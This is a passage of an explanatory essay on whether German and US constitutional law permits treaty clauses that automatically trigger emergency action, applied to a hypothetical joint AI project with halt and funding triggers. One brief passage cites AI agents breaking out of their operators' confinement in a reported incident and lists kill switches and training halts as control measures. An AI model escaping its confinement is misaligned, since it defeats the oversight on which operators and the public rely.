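# Constitutional limits on committing in advance to internationally triggered emergency action

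## What is a pre-agreed trigger, and where does national law enter?

A pre-agreed trigger is a treaty clause under which a defined finding or vote by an international body obliges the member states to act, with no new negotiation between them. They may have to send troops, pay money or stop some activity. United Nations members, for example, must already carry out binding Security Council sanctions, and euro-area states have pledged capital that their common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, can call in at short notice. In both cases, governments commit themselves before they know whether an emergency will occur.

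Under national constitutions, the usual order is that an emergency occurs, the government proposes a response, and the legislature votes on the troops, money or new law. A legislature can instead give advance authorization, approving the act before any emergency exists. It then decides without knowing the circumstances, and people whom no national electorate chose determine whether an emergency has begun. How far a constitution allows this depends on the country and on what action the trigger requires.

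### Why a joint AI project might want triggers

Several writers have proposed that states develop the most advanced AI systems in one joint project under a treaty. The members of such a project might want a halt trigger, which requires AI training to stop, or a funding trigger, which requires each member to pay a further contribution. The usual argument for both is that they let members act quickly.

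Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of that argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. They cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI systems did 1% of research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Using historical data on how much progress additional research effort produces, they calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation holds only if the historical returns persist and no shortage of computing power or data slows progress, and they call the evidence preliminary. They advise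 governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, because normal policymaking would be too slow. A pre-agreed trigger is one way to do this by treaty.

The evidence on how slowly governments move is more anecdotal. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that when the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the White House expected it to meet by November, up to two months later. Legislatures can be much quicker under pressure. In October 2008 the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, passed a bank rescue law within a week. The US House of Representatives, however, voted down a bank rescue bill that September before passing a revised one four days later.

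The case for a trigger probably rests on certainty as much as on speed. A parliament may well decide within a week, but the other members cannot know beforehand what it will decide. A council of governments has the same weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt advanced AI, under which every new measure needs consensus between the United States and China. If the danger calls for a stop within hours, neither a parliament nor a council is likely to be fast enough.

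### What the published proposals would allow

No joint project of this kind exists, and the plans for one vary widely. Many are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals that use the label. Some are for testing models or securing European computing power, and others are for jointly building frontier systems.

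Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a strict version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) One secure facility would have the sole right to train advanced models. Its staff would be able to abort a training run at signs of dangerous capabilities, and would stop building whenever they could not prove their models safe. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. They would enforce the ban through the companies that rent out computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside the legislation this would take, so their plan assumes that each member state can find the legal power to stop training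 runs outside the facility.

A more recent plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation behind the first global communications satellites. It is a research note that its author calls closer to work in progress. Germany would be one of nine founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and all of them would have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding member, mainly to guard against a US takeover of the project. The note does not settle whether one leader could use a switch alone.

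The draft treaty in the note reserves a list of major decisions for a two-thirds majority of votes, and the summary adds the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Stopping one of the project's own training runs is not on the list, so the United States could decide it alone by simple majority. Forethought defends the general design by arguing that limiting the other members' influence to a few decisions keeps the project from being slowed down by bureaucracy. The "responsible scaling policy" that the members would adopt by supermajority could provide something closer to a halt trigger, since such policies tie levels of AI capability to required safeguards. The note relies on selling shares in stages to raise money and contains no duty to pay more in an emergency.

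*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closest to proposing a true halt trigger. It calls for clear risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, and for emergency pauses that either the technical staff or the leadership can start. A board of technical experts, with authority from an act of Congress, would approve or refuse the training of new models. The board's legal power would thus come from a single national legislature, while a treaty among nine or more states has no such single source.

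Other writers would leave the decision to halt until the need arises. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a unified project on which the signatories could keep imposing restrictions as needed, and concedes that it would take a perhaps unprecedented level of coordination. All of this is politically some way off. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In an open letter that appears in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), roughly 400 scientists asked for a body that sets containment standards and keeps a register of incidents, which is much less than a joint project.

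### Bound abroad, without authority at home

When a state has ratified a treaty with a trigger in it and the finding arrives, three legal questions follow. International law determines whether the treaty binds the state towards the other members. The constitution and statutes determine whether any national body has the authority to perform the act. Whether a court can stop the act depends on who may sue and what judges are willing to review. The answers often differ, and most confusion about triggers comes from assuming that if the treaty binds the state, a national body must have the authority to act.

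The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on whether a treaty binds. Germany is a party to it. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though its government treats much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty that records it. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also describes the Convention as a codification of established custom.

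Under Article 27, a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If Congress refuses to appropriate the money a funding trigger requires, the other members can still hold the United States in breach. Article 46 makes a narrow exception, allowing a state to contest its consent to a treaty if that consent violated an internal rule on the competence to conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must have been manifest, meaning objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

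States rarely succeed in using this exception. Nigeria tried in a boundary dispute with Cameroon that the International Court of Justice decided in 2002. Its head of state had signed a declaration on the maritime boundary in 1975, and Nigeria argued that its constitution had required further approval, which was never given. The Court agreed that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental. But it found no manifest violation, because a limit on a head of state's power to sign is not manifest unless it is at least properly publicised, and because states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional developments.

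Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties concerns how a state consents to a treaty, but the constitutional obstacle to a trigger usually appears when the state has to perform its obligation. If the US Senate consented and the president ratified in proper form, a later refusal by Congress to provide the money does not undo that consent. Article 27 does not resolve the problem, because it governs relations between states and does not authorize the Treasury to release funds. The state then owes a sum that none of its officials may lawfully pay. Treaty drafters can avoid this by adding that each member will act in accordance with its own constitutional processes, as the North Atlantic Treaty does, but the other members then lose the certainty that a trigger was meant to provide.

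Some treaties do supply authority at home. A self-executing treaty becomes law that domestic courts can apply as soon as it takes effect for the state, while a non-self-executing treaty binds the state internationally but needs a statute before courts or officials can enforce it. The US Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals after US authorities failed to tell them of their right to consular help. The Supreme Court accepted that this judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that no treaty made it enforceable in US courts without a statute, and that the president could not make it enforceable by memorandum. Texas executed José Medellín that August. In Germany the Bundestag approves important treaties by statute, which gives them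 the rank of federal law, but a court or agency can apply a provision directly only if it is precise enough. Even a clause that training must stop within a day does not specify which agency gives the order or what happens to a company that ignores it.

A court may never decide the question of authority if nobody is entitled to sue. In Germany, parliamentary groups can bring a case against the government in the Federal Constitutional Court to defend the Bundestag's rights. US federal courts generally require the person suing to have suffered a concrete injury, which individual members of Congress seldom have. A company ordered to shut down a training run would have such an injury in either country.

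### The four kinds of act

Which constitutional rule applies depends on what the trigger demands. The acts fall into four kinds.

| What the trigger demands | Main rule in Germany | Main rule in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Using force | The parliamentary reservation: armed forces may deploy abroad only with the Bundestag's approval, in principle given beforehand | Congress has the power to declare war; the president commands the forces |
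| Paying money | Overall budgetary responsibility: the Bundestag must keep control of basic decisions on revenue and spending | No money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that permits the payment for a stated purpose |
| Restricting private parties | Limits on property and on the freedom to carry on a business need a basis in statute | The government needs a statute, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give away its legislative power |
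| Running the project's own facility | The statute by which the Bundestag approved the founding treaty | The treaty or statute under which the United States joined |

The last row is the easiest case. When the head of a joint project switches off the project's own computers, nobody outside the project has to obey an order and no legislature has to vote that day, because the members agreed to this when they joined. The case is harder if the project hires a private company to do the training, as Forethought proposes, because the contract must then include the power to stop as well.

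### An invented case

The following case is invented, and no government has proposed it. The United States, Germany and several other states run a joint AI project under a treaty. A technical panel may certify any of three dangers that the treaty lists:

- a model has acted outside the environment to which its operators confined it, as OpenAI's agents did in the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that Chan and colleagues describe;
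- a model can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon;
- automated research is raising the abilities of new models faster than the project can test them.

Clause A is a halt trigger. Once the panel certifies a danger, all training above a compute threshold stated in the treaty must stop within 24 hours, both at the project's site and anywhere in the members' territory. Published suggestions for such a threshold range from 10^24 FLOP in the MAGIC plan to 10^27 FLOP in Forethought's.

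Clause B is a funding trigger. After a certification, the project's council may vote to call up to €4 billion from the members, payable in seven days. The United States owes 40% of any call and Germany 25%, so a full call costs them €1.6 billion and €1 billion. The other members share the remaining €1.4 billion. A full call would equal about a third of the average annual budget of a European CERN for AI, which the Centre for Future Generations has put at €35 billion over three years.

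Neither clause requires force. Clause B concerns only money. Clause A is a single sentence in the treaty, but it covers two different kinds of act. The director can order the stop at the project's site. In the members' territory, the training may belong to a company in Texas or Bavaria that never signed the treaty, so a national authority must have the legal power to make that company stop within the same 24 hours.

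## Can the Bundestag approve an armed deployment in advance?

The Bundestag can, and normally must, approve an armed deployment before it begins. It can probably also approve one that will start only once an international body decides it should, provided that the crisis and the mission are already known. It most likely cannot use a single vote to approve all the deployments an alliance may order in future. Neither clause of the hypothetical AI treaty requires troops, but the deployment cases show in detail how specific an advance authorization must be to satisfy German judges.

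### How the Court arrived at the rule

No article of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires a parliamentary vote before soldiers go abroad. That requirement, known as the parliamentary reservation, dates from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994). In 1992 and 1993 the government had decided to send forces to help enforce United Nations measures in the former Yugoslavia and to support a UN mission in Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats (SPD) sued, as did the Free Democrats (FDP), who were part of the government. The Court held that the constitution allowed such missions but that the government needed the Bundestag's approval for them, in principle before the soldiers left.

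The judges reached this result by reading several provisions together. The Bundestag, with the consent of the chamber that represents the federal states, determines whether Germany is under armed attack. The budget it passes must show the size and structure of the forces. It has a defence committee that can investigate the military, and a commissioner who protects soldiers' basic rights. The judges also relied on a reform of October 1918 that had required parliament's consent for declarations of war. They concluded that the Basic Law creates a "parliamentary army", which the executive may not control alone.

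Because the rule is constitutional, the Bundestag cannot remove it by ordinary legislation. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015), the Federal Constitutional Court added that a statute cannot conclusively define which deployments need approval. The court also described the Bundestag's right as a power of consent without a power of initiative, which means the Bundestag can permit a deployment but cannot order one. A government that holds an advance authorization may therefore leave it unused, so a Bundestag vote alone cannot assure treaty partners that German soldiers will come.

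### Joining an alliance and sending the soldiers

Article 24(2) of the Basic Law allows Germany to join a "system of mutual collective security" and to accept limits on its sovereignty in doing so. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that when the legislature approves a treaty to join such a system, it also consents to German soldiers joining the organisation's integrated units and serving in operations under the organisation's command, as far as the treaty already provides for this. But the court still required the Bundestag to decide separately on each deployment.

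These two holdings are consistent because approving the treaty allows Germany to take part in the alliance's operations, while approving a deployment commits particular soldiers to a particular conflict. The Court applied this distinction even to the duty to help an ally under attack. Parliament has accepted that duty in principle and must take it into account, but it must still decide on each deployment.

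It also matters which body triggers the action. According to taz's *Bundeswehr in der Straße von Hormus*, the Court has accepted the UN and NATO as systems of mutual collective security since 1994, and recognised in 2019 that German forces may also take part in EU missions. It has not decided whether an informal coalition of states is enough. Germany joined such a coalition against the Islamic State group in 2015, and the Left party challenged the mission, but the Court dismissed the case as inadmissible. Germany might therefore be unable to take part in military action triggered by an informal coalition, even if the Bundestag were willing.

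### The passage on graded participation

The best textual support for advance authorization is a short passage near the end of the Court's 1994 reasoning on the parliamentary reservation. After setting minimum requirements, the Court left the form and extent of parliamentary involvement to the legislature. It suggested that a statute could vary the timing and intensity of control, especially for deployments that allow no delay or are plainly of minor importance. It added that, within Germany's international obligations, it may be appropriate to vary parliamentary involvement according to how closely a treaty-based programme of military integration already regulates that kind of deployment.

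A treaty might commit its members only to help each other, or it might also list the events that start an operation, the forces each member must supply and the limits on what those forces may do. If the Bundestag approves the more detailed treaty, it has already decided much of what a deployment vote would cover. On the Court's reasoning, the legislature could then require less at the deployment stage, perhaps a quick committee procedure or a vote only if members of the Bundestag object. This arrangement is close to a pre-agreed trigger.

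However, the Court spoke of grading parliament's involvement, not abolishing it. In the same part of the judgment, it insisted that any statute must give sufficient effect to the principle of formal parliamentary participation. The passage is also addressed to the legislature, so a government cannot rely on it until the Bundestag has passed a law that uses it. The Bundestag has made little use of it. Its 2005 statute graded parliament's involvement mainly by the size and danger of a deployment, and hardly at all by the detail of the treaty behind it.

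Alliances develop through decisions of their member governments, and under the 1994 judgment the German government may take part in many of these without a new treaty law. If a council of ministers sets the rules that prescribe a deployment, the Bundestag has never voted on them. The argument for reducing the Bundestag's later involvement is therefore much stronger where the treaty text itself specifies the triggers and the required response.

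### The AWACS flights over Turkey

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) concerned a deployment that the German government regarded as ordinary alliance business. On 10 February 2003, with a US-led invasion of Iraq approaching, Turkey asked to consult its NATO allies because it felt threatened. On 19 February NATO's Defence Planning Committee authorised the stationing of AWACS radar aircraft and Patriot air defence missiles in Turkey. The aircraft left their base in Geilenkirchen, Germany, a week later. By 17 April they had made 105 flights, all with Germans on board, and German soldiers made up about a third of the crews.

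The AWACS aircraft carried no weapons, but they could direct fighter aircraft and exchange data with the missile batteries. NATO's rules of engagement at first covered warnings and manoeuvres to push intruders off course. From 20 March, the day the invasion began, the rules also permitted attacks on any aircraft with recognisably hostile intent. On 19 March, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag that these were routine flights for strictly defensive surveillance and needed no vote.

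The FDP, by then in opposition, introduced a motion in the Bundestag calling on the government to seek parliament's approval. The motion failed by 303 votes to 274, with six abstentions. The party then asked the Court for a temporary injunction, which the judges refused, and the flights ended weeks later without incident. In its final judgment five years later, the Court found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights.

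A deployment needs the Bundestag's approval if there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. A mere possibility of fighting is not enough, but fighting need not have begun. The crews over Turkey met this test because they were part of a defence system that NATO had set up against a particular feared attack, next to a war that was about to start. The Federal Constitutional Court later restated the 2008 ruling as requiring judges to interpret the approval requirement in favour of parliament. It added that the need for a vote cannot depend on the government's own military or political forecast.

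The Bundestag approves an alliance's founding treaty once, and governments then reshape the alliance for decades with little parliamentary control. The judges treated the vote on using armed force as a check on that freedom. If a government could avoid the vote by classifying a deployment as alliance routine, that check would disappear in the cases where the alliance had gone furthest beyond what parliament originally considered. This reasoning is in tension with the 1994 passage on graded participation, because an alliance decision that looks like the automatic application of an existing programme may be exactly the kind that calls for a vote.

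The Court found a violation even though a majority of the Bundestag had rejected a motion to demand a vote. It seems to follow that a majority cannot approve a deployment by letting the government proceed without a vote. A standing authorization would have to be a formal decision on a government request, and silence while an alliance plan goes into effect would not be enough.

The Bundestag also had enough time to decide. Nine days passed between Turkey's request and NATO's decision, and another seven before the aircraft moved. The Bundestag had been discussing a possible AWACS deployment since January.

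### When there is no time for a vote

The exception for imminent danger comes closest to a trigger. The government may provisionally order a deployment if waiting for the Bundestag would defeat the deployment's purpose, and it may take part in the corresponding alliance decisions. The 2015 judgment, which concerned a rescue flight, sets out the conditions in detail.

In February 2011, as civil war was breaking out in Libya, the German ministries decided to evacuate employees of German companies from Nafurah, a desert oil site. The foreign minister telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups on the evening of 25 February. The next afternoon, two military transport aircraft with armed soldiers on board flew out 132 people, 22 of them Germans. No one fired a shot. The Greens later demanded a retrospective vote, but the foreign minister refused, arguing that the flight had been a humanitarian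 service, not an armed deployment.

The Court rejected the government's narrow reading of what counts as a deployment. It held that a humanitarian purpose does not remove the need for approval, and that a deployment need not resemble a war or have any particular military importance. The judges reasoned that small operations can grow into large ones, particularly in unstable regions. But they ruled against the Greens because they accepted that the danger in Nafurah had been imminent.

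When a government relies on imminent danger to act alone, it must immediately bring a continuing deployment to the Bundestag's attention and withdraw the soldiers if the Bundestag asks. It need not seek a vote if the operation ended before the Bundestag could have decided, because a vote could no longer affect the operation. In that case it must still promptly give the Bundestag a substantive account of its reasons and what happened. The Court reviews in full whether the danger was imminent and gives the government no margin of judgement. The judges warned that otherwise the exceptional power to act alone could become the norm.

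If a treaty relied on this exception, an international body's finding might be good evidence of imminent danger, but a German court would still examine the danger for itself. If the treaty gave members 24 hours to send forces, the government could argue that no vote was possible in time. Its critics could answer that the urgency came from a deadline the government had negotiated years earlier. The Court has not decided such a case, but its warning about exceptions that become the rule suggests that it would be wary of a treaty designed to make the exception apply. The Bundestag can also recall any forces sent under the exception, so the other members could be promised only a few days' help.

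### European duties to deploy

In June 2009 the Court reviewed the Treaty of Lisbon, which added a clause obliging European Union members to assist a member state under armed attack. Opponents argued that the Union might now be able to commit German soldiers. The Court held that European integration cannot override the parliamentary reservation, so Germany cannot transfer the decision to the Union. It read the assistance clause as leaving each state considerable freedom to choose what help to give, with no automatic duty to send forces.

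The judges also held that if the governments in the EU Council tried to create such a duty by a decision on a particular mission, Germany's representative would have to vote against any proposal that violated or bypassed the reservation. Because the Council decides on military operations unanimously, Germany's vote against a proposal would stop it before it bound anyone.

That safeguard is absent if a majority of members or a panel of experts makes the finding, because Germany has no veto at that stage. The German government would have to protect the Bundestag's role when negotiating the treaty, for instance through a clause on constitutional processes like the one in the North Atlantic Treaty.

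### What the government must put in a request

The Bundestag took up the Court's invitation to legislate by passing the Parliamentary Participation Act, in force since March 2005. Under the Act, preparation and planning need no approval. Neither does humanitarian aid in which soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence, if no one expects them to be drawn into fighting. Anything above that threshold needs approval, which only the government may request. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so its only way to add a condition the government does not want is to threaten to vote no.

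The request must describe the deployment in detail. The Act has no separate form for standing or conditional approvals, so one can test such an approval by checking which required items a government could fill in before a crisis. The example here is a force Germany keeps on standby for an alliance.

| Item in the request | What the government could state before a crisis |
|---|---|
| Mission | A general type, such as evacuation or separating the parties to a conflict |
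| Area | A large region at best |
| Legal basis | The alliance treaty, though not a Security Council resolution that does not yet exist |
| Maximum number of soldiers | The size of the German standby contingent |
| Capabilities of the forces | The equipment of that contingent |
| Planned duration | The standby period, though not the length of an operation |
| Expected cost and its financing | The cost of standby, with only a rough guess for an operation |

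The government could state the military items quite precisely, but it could give members of parliament only a vague description of what the soldiers would be fighting for and where.

The Act offers a simplified procedure for deployments "of minor intensity and implications". These involve few soldiers, are recognisably of lesser importance and do not amount to taking part in a war. The Act's typical examples include reconnaissance teams and individual soldiers serving with allied forces or in UN, NATO and EU missions. The government sends its request to all members, and the deployment counts as approved after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members ask for a normal debate and vote. Members can therefore approve by staying silent, but only in response to a request for a specific deployment. The seven-day period is too long for an operation that has to begin within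 a day.

The Act follows the case law in allowing the government to act before the Bundestag approves when danger is imminent. It also allows this when a public debate would endanger the lives of people whom soldiers are about to rescue. The government must inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the operation, and submit its request for approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the deployment ends. The Act also lets the Bundestag recall deployments it has already approved.

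### Blanket approval

The practical demand for blanket approval came from NATO and the EU. In 2002 NATO agreed to create a Response Force, whose units take turns on standby and should be able to start moving within about five days. The EU followed with battlegroups of roughly 1,500 soldiers. A multinational unit may be useless while one of its main contributors waits for a parliamentary vote.

In 2004 the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which advises the Bundestag and the government, proposed a form of advance approval for the NATO Response Force. The Bundestag's own research service opposed a general mandate in 2007. In 2012 two Christian Democratic (CDU) members of parliament, Andreas Schockenhoff and Roderich Kiesewetter, revived the idea in another form. They wanted the Bundestag to vote annually on Germany's contribution to integrated European forces, leave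 decisions on individual deployments to the government, and keep the right to recall the troops.

Supporters of such plans can point to the 1994 passage on graded participation. The Bundestag would know a response force's agreed units, command arrangements and categories of mission when it voted. It would also vote when Germany makes its promise to the allies, rather than later, when refusing would do serious diplomatic damage. On this view, an early vote may give parliament more real influence than a late one.

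The legal case against advance approval is stronger. The Court ties the need for approval to the political and military situation in which soldiers are likely to meet armed force, and that situation cannot be assessed before a crisis. If the Bundestag approves the force as a whole, it decides on the force's composition but leaves the decision to go to war to the alliance. The right of recall does not fully solve this problem, because the Court in principle requires consent before deployment, and parliament is in a weaker position once soldiers have been sent. The Court has not ruled on blanket approval as such, so its validity is still arguable. But a government that relied on it would be taking a legal risk, because the reasoning of both the 2008 and 2015 judgments weighs against it.

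The Bundestag has gone further for crises that had already begun. On 16 October 1998 it approved, with 500 of 580 votes, German participation in air strikes that NATO was threatening against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Negotiations followed, and a newly elected Bundestag took office. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999, and German aircraft took part on the basis of the October vote. When the PDS, a left-wing opposition party, challenged the campaign, the Court dismissed its application the following day because the Bundestag had given its approval. NATO had therefore been able to decide, for five months after the vote, whether and when to use the authorization.

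That is a working example of advance authorization with an external trigger. It was not a blanket approval, because members knew the adversary, the region, the type of operation and the reason for it. In November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, the Bundestag stretched advance authorization again by approving up to 3,900 soldiers for a year of operations against terrorism, in an area that included the Arabian Peninsula, Central Asia and north-east Africa. Critics called this a stockpiled decision, meaning one that parliament makes to hold in reserve. Even so, it had an end date, a limit on troop numbers and a purpose arising from one known event.

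Current standing mandates are more restrictive. NATO's Sea Guardian is a permanent maritime security operation in the Mediterranean, and the Bundestag votes regularly on whether German ships should stay in it. The mandate approves routine patrols in advance but sets conditions for the riskier step of entering the territorial waters of a state outside NATO. According to Hausding (2026), writing in *Fortsetzung des Bundeswehreinsatzes „Sea Guardian“* before the November 2026 vote, that state must agree, NATO's governing council must decide on the entry, and the Bundestag must give further approval.

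### The Rühe Commission and the 2016 bill

In 2014 the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats set up a commission, chaired by the former defence minister Volker Rühe, to review the Act. It was asked to reconcile parliament's rights with Germany's growing dependence on shared forces. That dependence was a reasonable concern, since German soldiers make up a third of the crew of the AWACS fleet, which cannot easily fly without them. The Greens and the Left declined to take part because they suspected that the coalition wanted to weaken the reservation.

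The commission reported in June 2015 and did not recommend blanket approval. It proposed that the government report every year on the multinational forces that rely on German contributions, and that the Bundestag debate the report. Allies would then have a better idea of what to expect from Germany, but each deployment would still need its own vote. The commission also wanted the Act to name activities that normally need no approval, including service in permanent multinational headquarters and training missions in safe surroundings.

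The coalition groups put these ideas into a bill, which had its first reading in January 2016. By then the Court had delivered its Libya judgment, which gave legal critics a strong argument that a statutory list of harmless activities could not settle whether a deployment needs approval, because that depends on the constitution and the facts of the case. For example, an officer in a headquarters far from the front may be choosing targets. A merely illustrative list would add little certainty, and the government would risk another case like the one over Turkey if it treated the list as conclusive. The bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term in 2017.

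The parliamentary vote may also explain little of the allies' mistrust. In March 2011, when NATO began enforcing UN measures against Libya, Germany withdrew its crews from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. The government had abstained in the Security Council and did not want to join the operation, so a different statute on parliamentary procedure would not have kept the crews on board.

### Minehunters for the Strait of Hormuz

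The most recent dispute began in 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran in late February. Mines and attacks threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. In May Germany offered to clear mines and protect ships once the fighting stopped, as part of an initiative led by Britain and France. Such a mission needs a Bundestag mandate, and the government wanted to be ready before it had one.

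It therefore sent the minehunter *Fulda* and the supply ship *Mosel* to the eastern Mediterranean, from where, according to taz, they could have reached the strait in seven to ten days. This counted as preparation, which needs no approval. In June the ships went on through the Suez Canal with about 140 soldiers on board. According to ZDFheute's *Hormus-Einsatz*, the navy had added mine divers, autonomous systems and protective equipment for a possible mission.

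The voyage into the Red Sea had a different legal basis. According to Xinhua's *Germany sends naval vessels to Red Sea for possible Hormuz mission* (2026), Defence Minister Boris Pistorius argued that no new mandate was necessary because the ships were sailing under Aspides, an EU operation that protects shipping in the Red Sea. The Bundestag had approved German participation in Aspides in February 2024. That approval helped the government prepare for a Hormuz mission for which it had no mandate.

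For a few days a quick vote looked likely. ntv's *Kabinett soll Hormus-Einsatz schon kommende Woche beschließen* (2026) reported that the cabinet would take the first steps within a week. The defence ministry hoped to bring a mandate before the Bundestag by the summer break. On 18 June, *Abgeordnete zögern mit Bundeswehr-Mandat in Straße von Hormus* (2026) reported that members of the coalition were resisting this timetable. On 22 June, Deutschlandfunk's *Möglicher Einsatz der Bundeswehr in der Straße von Hormus derzeit unwahrscheinlich* (2026) quoted Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, as saying that both Iran and Oman would have to agree. Pistorius now said it was completely open whether the Bundestag would decide before the break.

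The mission then became less likely. On 1 July, LKZ's *Hormus-Hängepartie* (2026) described Pistorius as losing patience, with no operation in sight. Later that month, the navy pulled the two ships back from Djibouti to the eastern Mediterranean because German defence leaders had little hope of an early peace, according to Sprenger's *With no Iran war end in sight, Germany pulls back two navy* (2026). The *Mosel* returned to Kiel on 5 October after more than six months away. Another supply ship took its place, the *Fulda* received a new crew, and both ships remained on standby for Hormuz, according to Presse- und Informationszentrum Marine's *Tender Mosel kehrt zurück* (2026).

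The Bundestag came closest to a decision on 15 October, when it extended German participation in Aspides, with a ceiling of 350 soldiers (Deutschlandfunk, *Bundeswehr-Einsätze im Roten Meer und Südsudan verlängert*, 2026). The operation's area includes the Strait of Hormuz (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Bundeswehreinsatz im Roten Meer*, 2026). But special rules apply there, and Centrum.cz's *350 vojáků v Rudém moři, 50 v Jižním Súdánu. Berlín chce pokračovat* reported that Aspides currently has no power to clear mines or protect ships in that zone. The Bundestag had not voted on a mine-clearing mandate by the end of November.

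Critics say the affair proves that the rule has become too strict. Cicero's *Die Bundeswehr demonstriert wieder ihre parlamentarische Lähmung* argues that sending two specialised ships to clear a trade route is nothing like entering a war, and that most NATO governments would make the decision alone and answer to parliament afterwards. It adds that ministers like the vote because it spreads responsibility, and that constant votes on small missions devalue the votes on large ones. It proposes that the government decide alone on limited missions such as evacuations, mine clearance and logistics. France, by contrast, needed no parliamentary mandate and, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wie die Bundeswehr die Straße von Hormus sichern will*, had already moved an aircraft carrier close to the strait.

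Defenders of the rule reply that parliament needed to examine the details of this mission. The SPD group wanted careful deliberation because it still had open questions, according to *SPD sieht offene Fragen bei Bundeswehreinsatz in Straße von Hormus* (2026). The Greens' leader wanted to know the facts and the risks to the soldiers before taking a position. Events have so far supported this caution. Attacks on tankers in the strait were still increasing in November, as cash's *Trump* reported, so ships sent on a postwar mission could easily have been caught in the fighting.

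Cicero's legal argument is weaker than its political one. Cicero argues that the 1994 judgment does not require the same treatment for every small support mission. That is correct as to procedure, and the Bundestag could probably extend the simplified procedure to more missions. But the Court held in 2015 that the same threshold for requiring parliamentary approval applies to all deployments, whatever their military importance. If soldiers clearing mines can expect to come under fire, an ordinary statute cannot exempt their deployment from approval. A full exemption would probably need a constitutional amendment, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

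The parliamentary vote did not delay the ships in 2026 either. The government had set its own conditions: an end to the fighting, a basis in international law and the consent of the states on the strait. These were not met, and the Anglo-French mission had not started. The Bundestag could have voted in June for a mandate that would take effect once all the conditions were met, much as it had approved the Kosovo strikes before NATO decided to carry them out. The case law does not clearly forbid this. The members who resisted an early vote had political reasons: they did not want to approve a mission whose circumstances they could not yet judge.

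## Can Congress commit US forces to an international body's call?

Congress can probably authorize the president in advance to supply US forces when an international body calls for them. Section 6 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 already provides a way to do this. Congress may approve an agreement that lists forces for the UN Security Council, and the president may then supply those forces on the Council's call without another vote in Congress. The United States has never concluded such an agreement, so no president has used this power. Presidents since 1950 have fought large wars without this kind of advance authorization.

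### Article X and the Lodge reservation

The dispute goes back to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace. Article X of its Covenant committed members to preserve each other's territory and political independence against external aggression. This was weaker than a full pre-agreed trigger, because the League's Council could only advise members on how to meet that duty and generally needed unanimity to do so. But Article X did not make the duty conditional on approval by members' legislatures.

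President Woodrow Wilson, who had helped draft the League of Nations Covenant, told senators in August 1919 that Article X imposed a moral obligation, not a legal one. In his view, Congress kept its power to declare war because it would still vote when the time came. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and his allies thought this would be a vote in name only, because members of Congress would either feel obliged to approve a war they thought unwise or break the country's word.

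Lodge therefore drafted a reservation that the United States would accept no obligation under Article X, and no duty to use its forces under any other article, unless Congress so provided "in any particular case". He added that only Congress could declare war or authorize the use of US forces. Wilson answered that this cut the heart out of the Covenant, because no member could count on American help if Congress decided each time.

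On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39, because Wilson's supporters voted with senators who opposed the League. It then rejected the treaty without reservations by 53 to 38. In March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. The votes did not settle the constitutional argument, but treaty drafters now knew that the Senate would want the next treaties to specify a role for Congress.

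### Section 6 of the UN Participation Act

The UN Charter goes further than the Covenant because Article 42 lets the Security Council itself decide on military action. Article 43 obliges members to make forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". A member does not have to provide any particular troops until it has concluded such an agreement, which it ratifies under its own constitutional processes.

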